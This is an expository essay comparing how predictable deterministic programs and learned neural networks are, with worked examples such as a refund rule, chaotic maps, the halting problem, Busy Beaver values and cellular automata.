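# Deterministic programs and learned models: how far the behaviour of each can be predicted

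## Programs, learned models and what it means to predict them

A computer program, in the ordinary sense, is a set of instructions that people write, or have a tool write, and its text states what the computer does at each step. Payroll systems, lift controllers and web browsers are programs. A learned model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure, not a person, sets the weights by adjusting them gradually until the function's outputs fit a large body of example data. The systems that recognise faces or answer questions in English are learned models. Nearly all of them are neural networks, which compute their output through many layers of simple sums.

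Programs and learned models run on the same computers. Petricek (2020), in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, asked how they differ, since in both cases a machine deterministically executes one instruction after another. Yet people expect to know in advance what a payroll system will do, while engineers who train neural networks often find out what their networks can do by trying them. The argument over how deep this difference goes is partly about facts, but a good deal of it arises because people use "deterministic", "repeatable" and "predictable" as if they meant the same thing.

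### State, instruction and trace

The state of a computer is everything it holds in memory at one moment that affects what it does next. That covers the values in its variables and also its current place in the program. An instruction turns one state into another, sometimes with the help of an input from outside:

next state = f(state, input)

A run applies this rule repeatedly, and its trace is the list of states it passes through, in order. The British mathematician Alan Turing gave a very small example in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). A wheel clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless someone holds it with a lever, and a lamp lights in one of the three positions. The machine has three states and two inputs (lever on, lever off), so a table with six entries gives the next state in every case.

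Each instruction in a program specifies a change to the computer's memory. In *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024) give the example x ← x + 1. If x has the value A before the instruction, it has the value A + 1 afterwards, which computer scientists write as {x = A} x ← x + 1 {x = A + 1}. They add what they call a crucial addendum, that all other variables keep their values. Without it, nobody could tell what the memory held after the instruction. When every instruction in a program meets both conditions, the starting state and the inputs fix one unique sequence of states. The addendum also lets someone who wants to know why x is wrong skip every line that does not assign to x.

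### A refund rule as a program

A shop refunds a purchase if it is under 30 days old and costs under £100. That sentence is a specification, a statement of what a system should do, written independently of how the system does it. As a program it takes three lines:

```
1  if days >= 30: return "refuse"
2  if price >= 100: return "refuse"
3  return "refund"
```

Suppose a customer bought a £40 kettle 15 days ago. The program starts at line 1 with days = 15 and price = 40. The condition in line 1 is false, so the program moves to line 2 without changing either value. The condition there is also false, so line 3 returns "refund". For a £40 kettle bought 45 days ago, line 1 returns "refuse" and the program stops. For a £90 coat bought 27 days ago, the program goes through all three lines and returns "refund". If the shop's computer refused the coat instead, the fault would be in a particular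 line. Perhaps someone typed 20 instead of 30 in line 1.

This is linear causality: each step brings about the next in a known order, so one can trace an effect back to a particular earlier step. Most real programs are more complicated. Even here, line 1 is a branch, and the data determine which line comes next, so the text of the program differs from the trace of a run. A loop increases the difference. If the shop runs the three lines over every purchase of the year, the text grows only by the loop instruction, while the trace grows to many thousands of steps. Turing considered looping instructions very important because they let a machine repeat the same few orders until some condition holds.

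Feedback also makes a program's decisions harder to explain. Suppose head office adds code that lowers the £100 limit whenever the month's refunds pass a certain total. Monday's refunds can then help cause Friday's refusals, so explaining why the shop refused one customer requires looking at the refunds it gave earlier that month.

Parallel threads, in which several strands of a program run at once, make behaviour even harder to predict. Suppose the day's refund fund holds £100 and two tills each want to pay out £80. Both check the fund, find enough money and pay. Had one till been a few milliseconds slower, it would have found £20 and refused. The text of the program doesn't determine which of these happens. Lohstroh, Menard and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Lingua Franca for Deterministic Concurrent Systems*, find the same problem even in actors, a more disciplined way of organising such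 programs than threads. Unless something constrains the interactions between actors, they admit nondeterminism, and the programs may then behave in unintended ways and become harder to test. When Edward Lee (2015), in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, listed the deterministic models that engineers have used with most success, the entry for software was "single-threaded imperative programs", which excludes programs with parallel threads. Branches, loops and feedback can make the chain of causes in a single-threaded program very long, but once a run is over there is still one chain to follow back. With parallel threads, there may be no way to reconstruct the chain unless someone recorded the timing.

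### The same rule in a small network

Here is a neural network for the same job, small enough to work through by hand. The weights are invented; in a real case, training would have set them, probably from records of past refunds.

```
d  = days / 30
p  = price / 100
h1 = max(0, 1.3d + 0.4p - 1.2)
h2 = max(0, 0.3d + 1.5p - 1.3)
y  = 0.5 - 1.1*h1 - 0.9*h2
refund if y > 0
```

One computation of a network's output from its input is a forward pass. These are the forward passes for the three purchases from before:

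| Purchase | d | p | h1 | h2 | y | Network | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days, £40 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | refund | refund |
| 45 days, £40 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.91 | 0 | about -0.50 | refuse | refuse |
| 27 days, £90 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | about -0.15 | refuse | refund |

The model wrongly refuses a refund for the coat. To find out why, one can try an intervention, that is, change one part of the system while holding the rest fixed to see what that part causes. Setting h1 to zero raises y to about 0.21, which means a refund. Restoring h1 and setting h2 to zero instead gives a y of about 0.14, also a refund. Neither quantity is large enough to cause the refusal by itself. The refusal comes from their sum, so no single line contains the mistake.

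Each weight affects many cases at once, which also makes the network awkward to repair. Raising the 0.5 in the last sum to 0.7 gets the coat its refund, with y at about 0.05. But it also raises y for a £10 mug bought 39 days ago from about -0.08 to about 0.12, so the network now refunds a mug it used to refuse correctly.

The network follows a fixed procedure. After the two divisions, it performs the same fifteen operations in the same order for every purchase, whereas the program executes one, two or three lines depending on the data. The addendum about unchanged variables also holds for the network, since the line for h1 changes only h1. A fixed sequence of instructions therefore cannot be what makes the program easier to read, or the network would be the easier of the two.

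The shape of the network does not hide the rule either, since a person could choose weights for the same shape so that h1 = max(0, d - 1), h2 = max(0, p - 1) and y = 0.001 - h1 - h2. This version differs from the shop's rule only very slightly at the limits (it would pay out on about £100.10). Anyone can read it, because h1 is the time over the limit, h2 is the money over the limit, and either one is enough to refuse the claim. The program was readable because each condition in the specification had its own line, which a programmer arranges on purpose. Training moves the weights towards whatever fits the examples, and in general nothing in the process favours weights whose meaning a reader could identify.

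People have argued about this by asking whether AI is software at all. *AI Is Not Software*, a post on the forum LessWrong, grants that the code that trains a model is software, but holds that the model itself, which training has "grown", is a set of numbers and needs a different way of thinking. One reader objected that the computer "is quite literally executing code" to produce the output, which is correct, as the six lines above show. Another commenter made the stronger part of the post's case with a comparison, saying that an AI system is software in something like the way a human being is chemistry. It is true that a person is chemistry, but knowing this usually doesn't help explain why they did something.

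In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025) also accepts that a trained network with fixed weights is deterministic in theory. He thinks it differs from a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a program, because it can't be traced step by step. But anyone can trace a network. *Modelwerk*, a hobby project of 2026, implements several kinds in plain Python so that a reader can follow any output down to a single multiplication. The difficulty is that the trace is a list of multiplications, and no step in it means "too old" or "too expensive".

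Size makes a network even harder to understand. Petricek, drawing on work about computer simulations in physics, notes that the paths along which data can flow multiply with every layer. The refund network has four such paths, from two inputs through two intermediate quantities. A network with ten layers of a hundred units each has 10^20 paths leading out of each input. Petricek acknowledges that large ordinary programs are hard to understand too, but somebody wrote each line and can sometimes be asked about it. To explain a weight, one would have to go back through the entire learning process.

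### Deterministic, repeatable, predictable

A system is deterministic if the same starting state and inputs always produce the same run. It is repeatable if, in practice, a user who repeats a request gets the same output. It is predictable if a given predictor, with given resources, can work out a stated property of its behaviour in advance to a given accuracy. A system can have any one of these properties without having all three.

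The refund program is deterministic, but a customer can get different answers to the same request. If she asks about the kettle on day 29, the answer is "refund", but on day 31 it is "refuse", because the date is an input that she doesn't type. Whether the system is described as deterministic therefore depends on what one counts as an input, which is one reason Lee (2021), in *Determinism*, insists that determinism is a property of models and never of physical systems. For its answers to be repeatable, a deterministic program also needs all its hidden inputs to stay the same.

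A program's behaviour can depend on hidden inputs from the hardware and software it runs on. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a training program that gave identical results every time on each of two computers, but different results on the two. The computers had different graphics processors, operating systems and software libraries, any of which may have caused the difference. The two learning curves coincided at the start, because the networks began with the same weights, and then separated. For ordinary programs, Ladkin and colleagues list similar causes, such as processor faults, intermittent failures brought on by heat or humidity, and statements in the programming language C whose effect varies with the compiler that translates them into machine code.

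*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) distinguishes a particular trained model, which always gives the same output for the same input, from the whole procedure that produced it, which is not deterministic. If the shop trained its refund network twice, the two resulting networks might well disagree about the coat. Some of that variation comes from deliberate random choices, which probability theory can describe. Some comes from the hardware and software, where the usual guarantees of probability theory don't apply. PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, has a "deterministic mode" that suppresses part of the variation from hardware and software, though it can slow the work down a great deal.

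A program can also produce repeatable output when its run is not deterministic. For example, several threads can add up a column of whole numbers, each taking the next number whenever it is free. The order of the additions, and therefore the trace, may differ from run to run, but the total is always the same.

A pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a starting number into output that looks random, is the standard example of a system that is deterministic and repeatable but not predictable. The same starting number always gives the same output, which makes programs that use the generator testable. Ladkin and colleagues observe that one could in principle work out the result by writing down the state before and after every instruction. But the designers want this to take far longer than running the program, and for some generators it needs more computing power than anyone can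 reasonably obtain. The generator is therefore unpredictable only to somebody who has limited resources and is not allowed to simply run it.

Some properties of a process can also be predicted when the process is neither deterministic nor repeatable. Nobody can predict the next throw of a fair die, but a prediction that 6,000 throws will give between 900 and 1,100 sixes will be wrong about once in 2,000 such trials. Calling something "predictable" is almost meaningless without specifying which property is predicted, who or what predicts it, what resources the prediction takes and how accurate it is.

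### How a language model produces text

A language model is a learned model that works on text. It reads and produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A forward pass takes the text so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. It does this through multiplications and additions that use the model's weights, of which a large model has billions. The computer then turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It appends the token to the text and runs the next forward pass on the longer text.

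Temperature is the setting that controls how random the sampling is. If token i has the score z_i and the temperature is T, then

probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / (sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j)

Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The top-scoring token's probability rises to about 87 per cent at temperature 0.5 and falls to about 51 per cent at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, that probability approaches 100 per cent, and by convention "temperature zero" means always choosing the top-scoring token.

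The forward pass involves no deliberate chance. Randomness enters afterwards, in a few lines of sampling code that a programmer wrote, and Havlík rightly lists temperature among the sources of randomness that developers add on purpose. Setting the temperature to zero removes that source, though repeated requests may still return different texts because of small rounding differences in the hardware. It doesn't make the weights any easier to understand. The refund network has no random element, and its treatment of the coat is still obscure, so sampling is not what makes language models hard to understand.

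The loop from output back to input is feedback of the same kind as the shop's shrinking price limit. One unlikely token early on becomes part of the input for every later forward pass, so two answers that begin alike can end up very different. An agent extends this loop because it is a language model that repeatedly takes actions with tools, such as searching files or executing code, and reads the results. Work on agents shows that repeatability comes in degrees. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) uses a strict measure, the share of runs whose whole trace exactly matches the most common one. A single differing token in the text of the agent's plan prevents a match, even if every action was the same. A more lenient index averages the similarity of plans, tool use, states and outputs. Success at the task is scored separately, because a run "can be deterministic and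 wrong, or correct and non-reproducible". The refund network is an example of the first, because it gives the same wrong verdict on the coat every time.

### Turing's programmer and Turing's teacher

People have long conflated determinism with predictability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* quotes the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1820 imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the position of everything at one instant. If it were powerful enough to analyse the data, he wrote, nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would see the future as well as the past. More than 150 years later, Karl Popper still defined determinism in terms of predictability.

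In 1950 Turing argued that computers come closer than the universe does to Laplace's picture, in which every later state can be predicted from a complete description of the present one. He classed computers as discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another, and wrote that it seems always possible to predict their later states from the initial state and the inputs. In the universe as a whole, a tiny error in the starting conditions can have a huge effect later. Moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre could decide whether a man is killed by an avalanche a year later or escapes. Turing held that this does not happen in discrete-state machines, because a switch slightly off its proper position still counts as on.

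That argument covers physical disturbances too small to change a digit, but it does not help a predictor who has one digit wrong. Ladkin and colleagues describe a short program that starts from x = 0.534, repeats x ← λ(1 - x²) - 1 a very large number of times, and then reports whether x is below 0.5. The machine gets the same result every time it runs the program. But with λ at 2, an error in a predictor's value of x roughly doubles at each step on average, so an error of one part in 10^16, about the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, grows as large as x itself in about fifty steps.

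The wheel has three states, but the computer then working at Manchester had, by Turing's estimate, about 10^50,000, far too many for anyone to write out in a table. Turing knew that a person therefore couldn't predict the machine that way, and in the same paper he rejected the idea that machines can never surprise us. He claimed that another digital computer, with enough storage and speed, could calculate what the machine would do. This means predicting a system by running it or a copy of it, which works exactly as well for the refund network as for the refund program.

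Turing distinguishes the two later in the paper, where he proposes building a simple "child" machine and educating it. He writes that the machine's teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict the pupil's behaviour. In the normal use of a computer, by contrast, the aim is to have "a clear mental picture of the state of the machine at each moment". He adds that this takes a struggle, and that most of the programs one could put into a machine would make it do something nobody can make sense of. The programmer therefore tries to follow the machine's internal state and often falls short, whereas the teacher has largely given up trying. Turing treated ignorance of a machine's internal workings as separate from ignorance of its behaviour, which many later writers have not done.

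Turing also addressed the question, which still puzzles newcomers, of how a machine can learn if its rules of operation are fixed. He answered that the rules that change are more limited and temporary than the ones that describe how the machine works. In a modern neural network, the weights are these temporary rules. Training changes them but not the code that runs the forward pass.

Writers on AI now express Turing's contrast as one between systems that are "built" and systems that are "grown". In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei credits this to Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, who likes to say that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms inside the model then form without anyone designing them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares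 call a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book on the dangers of AI, "Grown, Not Crafted". The book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* concede that AIs are code running on computers but deny that they resemble handcrafted software. According to Lawfare's account of the book's argument, engineers can read the logic of traditional software line by line, but nobody can do that with the hundreds of billions of numbers in an AI model.

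This description is fair for learned models but too favourable to programs. Amodei writes that a food delivery app lets him tip the driver because a human specifically programmed that in. That is true of the tip button, but programs also have bugs, which no one specifically programmed in. Turing's remark about the struggle to keep a clear mental picture of a machine's state applies to every large program that people have written since.

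Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, instead describes learned models as built, like ordinary programs. In a passage quoted in Willison (2022), he treats the dataset and the network's architecture as source code, which training compiles into a finished program. The comparison is useful to people who manage such projects, because much of their work goes into the data. It is less useful for predicting what a model will do, because source code states what to do in every case, while a dataset only contains examples. Someone who reads a thousand past refund decisions will still not know how the network will handle a new request.

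The cognitive scientist Sean Trott has used the metaphor himself, but in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* he has a more basic reservation about it, which is that it does not convey what people fail to understand, or why. Engineers know that a language model's first training task is to predict the next word, and they know how training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Where the weights are open, they also know the value of every weight and every operation in the forward pass. Trott finds two gaps in this knowledge. The first is that models acquire abilities nobody explicitly trained into them, and there is no good account of which abilities to expect. He compares this to a contraption of cogs and levers that someone trains to emit certain patterns of exhaust fumes, and that unexpectedly learns to drive. The second is that knowing every weight does not tell anyone which weights are responsible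 for which behaviour. The refund network has only the second gap, on a small scale. It has no unexpected abilities and all its weights are visible, but it took two interventions and some arithmetic to find out why it refused the coat.

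## What mathematics shows about foreseeing a deterministic program

In the 1830s the mathematician Charles Babbage planned the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that he never finished. In an 1842 memoir describing the engine, Ada Lovelace wrote that it had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing replied to a stronger claim, that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do, though he noted that Lovelace had not written "only".

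Turing answered that machines took him by surprise "with great frequency", largely because he worked out what to expect from them in a hurried and slipshod way. He attributed the view that machines cannot surprise us to the assumption that anyone who learns a fact immediately has all its consequences in mind, a mistake he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to. The assumption is nearly true for the three lines of the refund program, but it is false for chess, where the rules fit on a page and nobody knows whether White can force a win.

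Turing could have avoided many of his surprises by calculating more carefully. For some deterministic programs, though, careful calculation soon stops helping or takes as long as running the program. There are also questions about programs that no general method can answer.

### Errors that double

Consider a program that starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 - x). Here are two runs whose starting values differ by a thousandth:

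| Step | Starting from 0.300 | Starting from 0.301 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 | 0.271 |

Some trigonometry explains why the runs separate. Write x as sin²θ, where θ is an angle. Then

4x(1 - x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ)

so every step doubles the angle, and with it any error in the angle. After n steps the value is sin²(2ⁿθ). Eight doublings multiply an error by 256, which roughly accounts for the last gap in the table. An error of 10^-10 takes about 33 steps to grow as large as x itself, since 2^33 is about 8.6 billion. Each further decimal place in the starting value gains the predictor only three or four more steps. Yet the program, started again from the same digits on the same machine, goes through exactly the same values.

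The chaotic loop from Ladkin and colleagues, with λ at 2, is this same rule in different units (their number is 2x - 1). They point out that the computer rounds at every step and that the rounding errors double too, so after some fifty steps the computed value may be far from the mathematically correct one. Predicting what the program prints therefore requires copying its rounding exactly, and calculating more accurately would not help.

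This limits Turing's claim that discrete-state machines escape sensitivity to small errors. He wrote that reasonably accurate knowledge of such a machine's state gives reasonably accurate knowledge of its state any number of steps later. Knowing the first nine decimal places of x is reasonably accurate knowledge in the ordinary sense, but it becomes useless for prediction after about thirty steps.

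At temperature zero, most small errors have no effect on what a language model writes, because choosing the top-scoring token works like Turing's switch. A rounding error in the eighth decimal place of a token's score doesn't change the choice when one token leads by a clear margin, but it can when two tokens are almost tied, and the rest of the text may then be quite different.

### Odds for a deterministic program

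A toy pseudo-random number generator can be as short as the chaotic loop. One example multiplies x by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 1, this gives 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6 and then 1 again. Real generators use far larger numbers and mix them more thoroughly.

Nobody has proved that any pseudorandom generator lacks an efficient method for predicting its output. Such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, a well-known open question in computer science. Observing a program's output may not reveal whether it is deterministic or how to predict it. Turing remarked that a machine whose choices depend on the digits of π can look random to an observer. He also defied anyone to predict the replies of a small program he had written, which answered one sixteen-figure number with another.

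Statistics can apply to the failures of a deterministic program because chance affects which inputs it receives. Ladkin and colleagues wrote their paper against the view of some engineers that statistics cannot apply because deterministic software is not random. If a program always gives the right answer on some inputs and always gives the wrong answer on the others, and the inputs arrive with certain frequencies, then the wrong answers have a definite frequency too. The refund program with 20 typed instead of 30 in line 1 fails on exactly those purchases under £100 that are 20 to 29 days old. If 4 per cent of requests are of that kind, it gives a wrong answer 4 per cent of the time.

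Probability can also describe ignorance of something already settled. Ladkin and colleagues give the example of guessing how many orange Smarties are in a jar, where the number is fixed but people can still give sensible odds on it. They also imagine a robot hand throwing a die in a closed room. A spectator who films the release and has a good enough computer can calculate which face will come up, so the throw is a game of chance only for people who aren't allowed to film it.

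We can also calculate odds for the chaotic loop. Repeatedly doubling the angle and folding it back into the range from 0 to 90 degrees spreads it evenly over that range. Since x is below 0.75 whenever the angle is below 60 degrees, x will be below 0.75 after many steps for about two thirds of starting values. Ladkin and colleagues' program ends by testing whether x is below 0.75, in their units, so someone who cannot calculate the result should put the odds at two to one that it is.

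These figures depend on the mix of inputs. If more people return three-week-old purchases after Christmas, the faulty refund program will fail more often even though its code hasn't changed. The same reasoning applies to a learned model, since it doesn't matter whether a person or a training procedure produced the function. However, someone who finds the typing error in the refund program can list every purchase it affects, while there is usually no such list for a large network's failures.

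### The halting problem

In 1936 Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. This holds even when the program's text and input are known exactly and there is no time limit. Running the program gives the answer only if it stops, since a program still running after a year may stop the next day or never. Turing's proof relies on the fact that the text of one program can be the input of another.

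1. Suppose someone has written a program H that always finishes and always answers correctly. Given a program p and an input x, H(p, x) is "stops" if p stops on x, and "runs forever" if it does not.
2. Use H to write another program, D:

```
D(p):
    if H(p, p) = "stops": loop forever
    otherwise: stop
```

3. Run D on its own text. D begins by using H to find out whether D stops when its input is D.
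4. If H's answer is "stops", D loops forever. If the answer is "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong in both cases.
5. So no such H exists.

D has no hidden or random parts, and apart from its use of H it is two lines long. A different program might give the right answer about this D, though it would fail on a version of D built from that program. Turing made much the same point in 1950, when he discussed people who took the theorem as proof that minds are superior to machines. He wrote that a question that defeats one machine may be easy for another, and that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of such limits.

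In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that extends this result to nearly everything one might want to know about a program's behaviour. The theorem covers any property of the outputs a program gives for its inputs that some programs have and others lack. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

For example, suppose a shop had a checker that could tell, for any program, whether it would ever pay out more than £100. To find out whether a program p stops on an input x, one could write a new program that runs p on x and then pays out £200. The new program pays if and only if p stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem covers only what programs do. It is easy to check whether a program's text contains the word "refund" or has more than a hundred lines.

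### Five states and 47,176,870 steps

The halting problem is hard even for tiny programs. A Turing machine has a tape of squares, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads one square at a time. For each combination of internal state and symbol, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A five-state machine's table therefore has only ten entries.

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how many steps a machine with n states can run before it stops, starting from a tape of zeros. The maximum is called the Busy Beaver value S(n). No program can compute S(n) for every n, because it would solve the halting problem for these machines, since any machine still running after S(n) steps will never stop.

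The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that the fifth is 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine in 1989 that stops after that many steps, which is easy to check by simulation. The hard part was proving that every five-state machine still running after that many steps would run forever.

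There are about 16.7 trillion possible tables with five states. The collaborators reduced the number to 181,385,789 by leaving out duplicates and tables that differ only in entries the machine never reaches. They wrote programs called deciders, each of which can determine whether a machine ever stops for a large family of machines. Most deciders work by finding a set of situations that includes the machine's starting point, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never stops. Coq, software that checks every step of a proof, verified all the results. Since no decider can work for every machine, some were left over, and thirteen needed proofs of their own. One of these settles into a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, too many for anyone to have discovered the loop by running the machine.

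Experts have also been bad at predicting which of these questions people would answer. Radó wrote in 1963 that the situation for four states seemed "entirely hopeless". Allen Brady published the answer for four states in 1983, and in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the value for five. Blanchard and colleagues now predict that nobody will ever prove the value for six.

A six-state machine called Antihydra generates a sequence of numbers starting with 8. If a number is even, the machine multiplies it by 3/2; if it is odd, the machine multiplies it by 3, subtracts 1 and halves the result. This gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202 and so on. Antihydra stops if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. A calculation that treats odd and even as if they came up by chance puts the probability of this at less than 1 in 10^224,000,000, but nobody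 has proved that it won't happen. Blanchard and colleagues warn that poor probabilistic models can give a machine a 100 per cent chance of stopping when someone has already proved that it runs forever.

### What the theorems leave open

The refund program stops after at most three lines, and no theorem prevents anyone from knowing that. Turing and Rice ruled out a single method that works for all programs, but it can still be possible to prove things about a particular program, and people have proved important properties of some large ones. A programmer can also make such questions easy to answer, for example by using only loops that repeat a fixed number of times. An automatic checker can avoid the contradiction by sometimes answering "don't know".

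The theorems also assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Suppose a deterministic computer has N possible states and receives no outside input. If it is still running after N steps, it must have been in some state twice, so it will repeat the steps in between forever. Running it for N steps is therefore enough to determine whether it ever stops. This makes the question answerable in principle for a real computer, unlike for the ideal machine, but the test can take far too long to run. For the Manchester computer of 1950, N was about 10^50,000.

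The halting problem does not arise for a forward pass, because a forward pass performs a fixed list of operations and then ends. The refund network performs fifteen operations after its two divisions, and a large language model performs far more. Rice's theorem does not prevent anyone from finding out whether a particular model can ever give a particular output, because in principle one could try every input. The obstacle is the number of cases, as it was with the Manchester machine. A model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4,699 possible inputs.

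Generating text is different, because the loop continues until the model produces an end marker. At temperature zero, with a limit on how much text the model can read at once, the output must either end or eventually repeat itself forever, by the same argument about repeated states. At any higher temperature, the sampling formula gives every token some chance, including the end marker. Only finitely many texts fit within the reading limit, so the end marker's chance has a minimum above zero, and the output will eventually end with probability one, which is not guaranteed at temperature zero. In practice, many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which removes the guarantee, but operators set a maximum length anyway.

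An agent that can write and execute code is harder to predict, since any program may become part of its behaviour. Suppose a user asks an agent to run Antihydra, with as much memory as it needs, and to send an email if it stops. Even if the agent follows the request perfectly, nobody knows whether it will ever send the email, because whether Antihydra stops is an open problem in mathematics. Understanding every weight in the model would not solve that problem. An ordinary script of a few lines that did the same job would be equally unpredictable, so undecidability cannot explain why people find learned models harder to predict than programs.

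### When nothing is quicker than running it

Even when a question about a program can certainly be answered, finding the answer may take about as much work as running the program. Stephen Wolfram calls such a system computationally irreducible in *A New Kind of Science*. He contrasts this with chaos, where the predictor lacks exact information about the starting conditions. The rule 4x(1 - x) is chaotic but has a shortcut, because the formula sin²(2ⁿθ) gives the value at step n directly if the angle θ is known precisely enough. An irreducible system has no such shortcut, even for a predictor with complete information.

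His main examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that all change together according to a fixed rule. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, gives a short description of one of them, Rule 110. A 0 becomes a 1 if the cell to its right is a 1, a 1 becomes a 0 if both its neighbours are 1s, and all other cells stay as they are. Starting from a single 1, the first eight rows are

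```
00000001
00000011
00000111
00001101
00011111
00110001
01110011
11010111
```

Wolfram's case for irreducibility rests largely on how such patterns look and on numerical experiments. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld call its definition "somewhat loose", because it isn't always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of computer. Wolfram also allows for exceptions, writing in a passage quoted by MathWorld that one can skip ahead a limited number of steps in Rule 110 wherever the row contains only a few well-separated structures.

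The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965, means roughly that computers with sufficiently more time can solve problems that no program can solve with less. The argument resembles the one about halting. Suppose a predictor could take any program and work out, in half a trillion steps, what answer the program would give within a trillion steps when its input is its own text. One could then write a program D that uses the predictor on its input and gives the opposite answer. Run on its own text, D would finish in little more than half a trillion steps and give the opposite of the predicted answer, so the prediction would be wrong. No predictor, therefore, is always faster than running the program. But D is an artificial program built to defeat one predictor, and the theorem does not show whether Rule 110 or a payroll system can be predicted faster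 than by running it.

Cook proved that Rule 110 can imitate any Turing machine given a suitable starting row, but computer scientists assumed that the imitation took exponentially long. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a way to do it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the original computation. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) puts the number at about t² log t for a computation of t steps.

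Predicting Rule 110 for t steps is P-complete, which means that any problem solvable in polynomial time can be efficiently translated into such a prediction. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, a later survey by Neary and Woods (2011), explains what this implies for making the prediction in parallel. Some tasks become much faster when many processors share them. For example, processors that add numbers in pairs can sum a million numbers in only twenty rounds. If a reasonable number of processors could predict Rule 110 in a number of rounds that grows like a power of log t, every problem solvable in polynomial time could be sped up in the same way. This would mean that P = NC, which most computer scientists believe is false.

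This is weaker than irreducibility in several ways. It depends on an unproved conjecture, and it concerns the hardest starting rows, not typical ones. It also allows large speedups. A method that used many processors to predict a million steps in a thousand rounds would be consistent with it, but irreducibility as Wolfram defines it would rule out such a method.

Irreducibility hardly matters for a single answer from a learned model, because one can simply run the model. It matters for predicting how a model will respond to inputs nobody has tried, or how a model nobody has trained yet will behave. Neary and Woods's result also bears more on text generation than on a single forward pass, because each generated token depends on those before it, whereas a forward pass has a fixed number of layers and processors can share the work within each layer.

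Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* applies irreducibility to training. He built grids in which each cell follows one of two simple rules, and searched for a grid whose pattern would last exactly 50 steps. His training procedure switched the rule of one random cell at a time and kept the change unless it made the result worse. It easily found solutions, which varied with the random choices. He could not identify a mechanism in most of them, although he could build a simple solution by hand by putting the second rule in a single well-chosen place. He concludes that people should not expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained network does, only limited "pockets of computational reducibility".

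This agrees with the refund network, where a person could choose readable weights but nothing in training favours them. The argument is only suggestive for large models, because Wolfram's grids are tiny and finding no mechanism in them by inspection does not prove that there is none. Even if he is right, the theory does not determine how large the pockets are, or whether they include the behaviour people most want to predict.

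### Predicting without the details

Most predictions don't need every detail. In the toy generator above, the numbers look jumbled, but odd and even ones alternate, because 5x + 3 is even when x is odd and odd when x is even. If the sequence starts from 1, we can therefore predict that the number after a billion steps will be odd, without knowing anything else about the sequence.

Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for shortcuts of this kind in cellular automata. They wanted a map P that discards detail and a second rule B that works on what is left, such that

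P(A(x)) = B(P(x))

where A is the original system run for a fixed number of steps. In words, running the system and then discarding the detail must give the same result as discarding the detail first and then running B. For the generator, P keeps only whether x is odd or even, and B switches from one to the other.

*On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* reports an attempt to group the cells of each of the 256 simplest cellular automata and find a rule that the groups follow. The attempt succeeded for 240 of them, including Rule 146, whose patterns look random. The paper groups Rule 146's cells in threes and replaces each group with a 1 if all its cells are 1s and with a 0 otherwise. The groups then follow Rule 128, under which a solid block of 1s loses one cell at each end at every step. A block of 100 groups that are all 1s must therefore vanish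 after 50 steps of Rule 128, or 150 steps of Rule 146. This can be predicted without running Rule 146, but the prediction covers only which groups of three are all 1s, not the rest of the pattern.

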